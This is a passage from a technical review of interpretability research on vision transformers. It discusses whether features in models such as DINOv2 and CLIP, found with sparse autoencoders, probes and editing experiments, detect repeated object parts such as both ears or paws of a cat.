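None of the four studies tested this directly by training the same model with and without flipped images and comparing the left-right errors. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues added flipped images to their adapter's training data, with the left and right labels swapped. This raised accuracy on ambiguous matches from 71.9 to 73.9 per cent. So mirrored images can help a model separate the sides if the training treats a mirrored left paw as a right paw. But this result is for a small adapter trained with labels, and it doesn't show what caused the confusion in the original models.

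### What whole vectors can show about single units

All four studies compare or read whole feature vectors, so they give only indirect evidence about single units. In the version of DINOv2 that Hartwig and colleagues used, each vector has 768 numbers, one per unit. If the vectors for a left and a right paw matched on 760 of these numbers and differed on the other eight, they would be very similar, but some of those eight units might respond only to left paws.

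It is also possible that no single unit represents paws. The similarity could come from hundreds of units that each respond to fur, toes, the ground or the lower end of a leg. If so, the researchers produced a map that peaks on every paw by choosing a point on one paw and measuring similarity to it, and none of the units behind the map is a paw detector.

The results still make it unlikely that large models use entirely separate units for left and right parts, since the two vectors would then have little in common. They also rule out a code in which every unit responds identically to both sides. To find out whether any one feature covers all the paws, researchers have to break the vectors down into single features, for example with sparse autoencoders.

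## Sparse autoencoder features in vision transformers

The vectors for a cat's left and right paws are similar, but this doesn't show whether any single feature responds to every paw. The individual numbers in a patch vector, which researchers also call neurons, are poor candidates for such a feature. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that a concept may involve many neurons, and that a neuron may be involved in many concepts. This is why naming neurons one at a time, as Network Dissection does for convolutional units, often fails.

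A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have numbers. For example, a vector of two numbers can represent three concepts if each has its own direction:

| The patch shows | Patch vector | Wheel feature | Ear feature | Grass feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ear | (-0.87, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | (0, -1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel and ear | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

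The second number is 0.5 for both wheels and ears, so the neuron it represents responds equally to both. Each feature separates the concepts by multiplying the patch vector by its own direction, adding up the products and setting negative results to zero. When two concepts share a patch, as in the last row, each feature has only half its usual strength. If all three were present, the vectors would cancel out, so the scheme works well only if few concepts are present at once.

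### Training a sparse autoencoder on patches

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from data, without labels. Its encoder turns a patch vector x into a much longer list of features f(x), and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the example above, the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec would be the three directions, apart from a scaling factor, and the offsets would be zero. Training minimises

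$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given patch. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Stevens and colleagues kept every column of W_dec at length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns to compensate.

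The autoencoders were trained on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and on DINOv2. The versions used both had 12 layers and represented each image patch as a vector of 768 numbers, which the autoencoders expanded into 24,576 features. The training data were 100 million patch vectors from layer 11, computed from ImageNet photographs.

Each training example is a single patch vector, so the loss doesn't reward a feature for finding both ears of a cat. Unlike the loss for interpretable convolutional networks, it also doesn't penalise a second peak in the feature's response. After training, the encoder applies the same weights to every patch. In DINOv2, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives each feature a 16 by 16 map of responses. Attention moves information between patches, so the map shows where a feature is active, but not necessarily where the evidence for it is.

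### Removing a feature from birds and cars

Stevens and colleagues tested their interpretations by editing features. They encoded a patch vector, changed one feature, decoded the result and added back the original reconstruction error, so that nothing else changed. If w_k is the direction of feature k, and the edit changes its value from f_k to f'_k, the steps amount to

$$x' = x + (f'_k - f_k)\,w_k$$

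If the new value is zero, the edit changes only the patches where the feature was active.

For birds, they trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features to distinguish 200 species, which it did with 79.9 per cent accuracy. They then suppressed features that seemed to represent a bird's markings:

| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
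| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case, the new species resembles the old one but lacks the suppressed marking. This is good evidence that the features influence the classification. However, most of them represent colours rather than parts. A feature for blue feathers should respond to both wings of a blue jay, and to its tail, without being a wing detector. And because the classifier uses a single vector that summarises the whole photograph, a changed prediction doesn't show whether the response on a second wing mattered.

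Stevens and colleagues tested repeated instances more directly in DINOv2. They trained a simple classifier to give each patch one of 151 labels, such as "sand" or "car". In one street scene, they suppressed a car-like feature at every patch, and all the cars disappeared from the predicted labels. A van disappeared too, so the feature may represent something broader than cars.

This doesn't prove that the feature was active on every car. The editing tool also allowed negative values, which shift the vectors of patches even where the feature was inactive. The edited vectors also passed through one more layer of attention before reaching the classifier, so a change on one car could affect the label of another. The researchers could have counted the labelled cars on which the feature was active, but they relied on selected pictures and didn't measure how often a feature fires across all instances.

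A comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 shows that selected pictures can mislead. A DINOv2 feature responded to several images of Brazil, including its flag, and might have been mistaken for a "Brazil" feature. But the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. CLIP had a better candidate, which responded to Brazilian images but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Testing the feature on similar images from other countries is a useful check, but this one covered only a few images.

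### Wings and antennae of insects

Biologists need descriptions of species' physical traits, but writing them by hand is slow. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's features for BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect images, and used it to find body parts worth describing.

For each species and genus, the method counts the images in which each feature exceeds a threshold, then divides that count by the total for all features in the group. It treats a feature as distinctive of a species if the feature's share exceeds a minimum in both the species and its genus, and is higher in the species. The method then draws boxes around the patches where the feature is active, and a vision-language model describes what the boxes contain. This produced about 80,000 annotations on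 19,000 images.

One feature responded to wings and another to antennae in the example pictures, and Pahuja and colleagues say the features do so consistently. They don't report how many wings or antennae the features missed. The method doesn't need this information, because an image counts once whether the feature is active on one antenna or both. A typical description, "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented", would also be the same for one leg or six.

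Three experts, all coauthors of the paper, rated the quality of samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale. The mean rating was 3.91 with boxes from the autoencoder and 3.15 when the language model received only whole images, so the boxes seem to help the model focus on relevant parts. But a description can be correct even if the feature found only one of two wings, so the ratings provide little evidence about whether the feature detects every instance.

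Training BioCLIP, a model for recognising species, on the annotations gives weaker evidence that the part descriptions are useful. Its accuracy on a separate set of insect photographs rose from 34.8 to 39.9 per cent, but training on the same images with only species names raised it to 39.6 per cent.

### Features whose evidence lies elsewhere

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that a feature's most active patches do not always show what the feature represents, although most work on sparse autoencoders assumes they do. One CLIP feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background of a photograph, but the evidence for it was some spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image.

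Han and colleagues used attribution to estimate how much each part of an image contributes to one feature's response at one patch. Their preferred method, AttnLRP, starts with this response and distributes it backwards, first through the autoencoder's encoder and then through the transformer's layers, including attention, to give each patch of the input image a score. They call the map of these scores the feature's effective receptive field. Unlike the ordinary receptive field, it shows which parts of the image contributed to this particular response.

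A test of the scores started with a blank image and added patches from the photograph one at a time, beginning either with those that had the highest attribution scores or with those where the feature was most active. If attribution identifies the real evidence, the first order should restore the feature's response sooner. It did, by a wide margin across the layers, and AttnLRP did better than three other attribution methods. As expected, the advantage was modest for features that were active near their evidence. Because the test changes the input, it supports a causal claim, although a few patches on a blank background are unlike anything in the training data.

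The team trained a separate autoencoder for each layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, using 500 million patches per layer. They then inspected the first 100 features of each by hand and marked as non-local those whose most active patches didn't match their effective receptive field. Non-local features were rare before layer 9, and the few that appeared there responded only at the class token, an extra vector that the transformer uses to summarise the image. They became much more common in later layers, peaking at about 14 per cent at layer 22. Many represented abstract or composite concepts, such as "knight in armour" and "three".

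The count is a rough estimate. For a random sample of 100 features, a share of 14 per cent would be consistent with a true share of roughly 8 to 22 per cent, and the subjective judgements add further uncertainty. Still, the share is high enough to be a concern for the bird and insect studies, which both used the second-to-last layer of a 12-layer model. Pahuja and colleagues show one possible example, in which the boxes for a species of fly contained mainly background. Two language models described parts such as wings there, but a third reported no visible traits. The feature may represent the background, or it may depend on evidence from the insect.

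The 14 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a feature is active on one ear because of the other. Suppose a feature responds most strongly on a cat's left ear and more weakly on the right, and attention has carried the weaker response over from the left. A researcher who inspected only the strongest response would find both the activity and the evidence for it on the left ear, and would classify the feature as local. Finding the problem would require tracing the weaker response separately. Han and colleagues didn't report such a comparison for repeated parts, so their results give a reason to doubt multi-instance responses but don't show how many are misleading.

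### Covering one ear at a time

Covering one ear would help show whether that ear causes a feature's response at the other. The table gives hypothetical responses at the right ear's patch for three features whose responses to the original photograph look the same.

| Left ear | Right ear | Feature detects the ear at its own patch | Feature relies on the left ear | Feature relies on the rest of the head |
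|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Covered | Visible | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Visible | Covered | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Covered | Covered | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Covering only the left ear can show that a feature relies on that ear, but not whether the feature is a local ear detector or responds to the whole head. To distinguish these, the researcher also has to cover the right ear. If the feature still responds at the right ear's patch, the response must depend on other parts of the image. A feature may also need both ears, and covering either one would then remove the response.

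Real features would probably fall between these cases. If r(u, v) is the response at the right ear's patch, with u and v equal to 1 when the left and right ear are visible and 0 when they are covered, two differences describe the mixture:

$$\text{effect of the left ear} = r(1,1) - r(0,1), \qquad \text{effect of the right ear} = r(1,1) - r(1,0)$$

For a good local detector, the first difference should be close to zero and the second close to the full response. The test needs many photographs and a control in which the cover hides an equal area of background, because a grey square is itself an unusual input. Alternatively, one could leave the photograph unchanged and block attention from the right ear's patches to the left ear's, but information could still travel through a third patch, such as one on the forehead.

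### Shuffling the patches in multimodal models

Moving evidence is another way to test how a unit depends on position. Pan, Cao and colleagues did a version of this in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (2023), using LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two models that describe images in words. In both, a vision transformer turns the image into a sequence of vectors, which a language model takes as input. The team studied neurons in the language model, without a sparse autoencoder.

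They scored each neuron by how much it raised the model's preference for a word, such as "church", just before the model produced that word. The score is the neuron's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the word. They then shuffled the image vectors, scored the neurons again and calculated the share of the k highest-scoring neurons that stayed the same:

$$r_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{|S_k|}$$

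Here S_k and S'_k are the sets of top neurons before and after shuffling. If eight of the top ten remain, r_10 is 0.8. Across 1,000 images, the overlap was higher than for neurons selected by an earlier method, and Pan and colleagues concluded that the neurons are largely invariant to position.

This test shows only that the order in which the language model reads the vectors matters little, not that the neurons detect a part anywhere in an image. The shuffling took place after the vision transformer had processed the image, so the vector for a church tower still contained whatever attention had added from its surroundings, and possibly information about its original position. The average also included only words that appeared in the captions both before and after shuffling, which leaves out cases where shuffling made the model miss an object.

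The overlap also does not measure responses to several instances. The score uses the neuron's activation just before the word, not its activation on each image patch, and the word "bird" can describe one bird or a whole flock. The team mapped the top neurons' activity over the image in LLaVA, and in the example shown it was concentrated on the named objects. They marked the top 5 per cent of positions in each map but did not count how many labelled objects these covered.

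Pan and colleagues have better evidence that some neurons respond to the same concept in different images. Of the top 100 neurons for a given noun, all five sampled images shared more than 20 per cent in LLaVA and usually more than 40 per cent in InstructBLIP. Editing the weights of neurons for "bird" made LLaVA label birds as "cats" in other photographs too. These neurons clearly affect the captions, but the experiments tested whole objects and the words for them, not object parts.

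### Do patches encode which object they belong to?

Attention could carry evidence from one ear to the other more selectively if the network encodes that both belong to the same cat. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* tested for this with its two-patch classifiers, known as probes. The best probe multiplies the two vectors together after a learned projection:

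$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\right)$$

Here σ is again the sigmoid function. Multiplication matters because it helps show whether two patches match. Suppose one number is 1 for patches of the first car and -1 for patches of the second. Multiplying the numbers from two patches gives 1 if they show the same car and -1 if they show different cars. Adding them would give 2 or -2 for the same car and 0 for different cars, so no single threshold on the sum could separate the two cases. Attention also multiplies vectors from two patches, so it could in principle use the same information.

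In DINOv2-Large, the probe was right for 90.2 per cent of pairs. Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6 per cent, so the probe made almost two thirds fewer errors. It reached 82.9 per cent with CLIP, but only 76.3 per cent with MAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The amount of information about object membership therefore depends on how the model was trained. A probe that could only compare each number in one vector with the number in the same position in the other did worse than the full probe, which suggests that the information isn't confined to a few separate neurons.

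How well the probe distinguished individual objects also depended on the layer. In a test image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, it did best in the middle layers of DINOv2. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. This is only one image, but the result is consistent with the car feature in the second-to-last layer that seemed to cover every car in a street.

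On many images, Singal measured how much worse the probe was at separating objects of the same class than objects of different classes. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. Using only the similarity of the two vectors gave gaps of 4.8 and 6.0 points, so similar appearance doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

The signal's decline with the distance d between two patches of the same object approximately follows

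$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, DINOv3 had a λ of about 5.5 patches and a c of about 0.43. The part of the probability that depends on distance therefore falls by almost two thirds over 5.5 patches, and the probability levels off near 0.43 at longer distances. The two ears of a small cat might be well within 5.5 patches of each other, but the wheels of a car that fills the picture might not be. The exact values are uncertain because they varied with the probe and with how Singal grouped the distances.

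These results make it plausible that attention shares information within an object. In DINOv2's middle layers, patches that the probe classified as belonging together tended to attend to each other more, although the correlations in the examples were only 0.16 and 0.20. If attention carries evidence of ears this way, covering one ear should affect an ear feature's activation on the same cat's other ear more than on a second cat's ears. The probes can't confirm this, because they show what information a pair of vectors contains, not why a particular feature is active.

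### Features during training

The best layer for finding a feature can also change during a transformer's training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data. They trained sparse autoencoders on saved versions of each layer and matched features by comparing how strongly each image activated them.

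When features moved, they usually moved towards earlier layers, and mostly early in training. In the regions with the most movement, the average shift was about two and a half layers. At most 4 per cent of features moved towards deeper layers at any of the layers and times the team examined. Features in deeper layers became stable first. The results come from one small type of transformer, and the matching method can lose a feature if a later autoencoder splits it into several.

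This study can't show whether features learn to detect repeated parts, because it used only the class token. Each image has one class token vector, so a feature gives a single response for the whole image rather than a map of responses across it. Järve and colleagues chose the class token partly because information from the whole image can leak into patch vectors and make their features harder to interpret. They left patch vectors to future work. They also cite evidence that, in images with several objects, the class token represents the main object better than the others. A feature read from it might therefore respond to the most prominent cat and miss a second one in the background.
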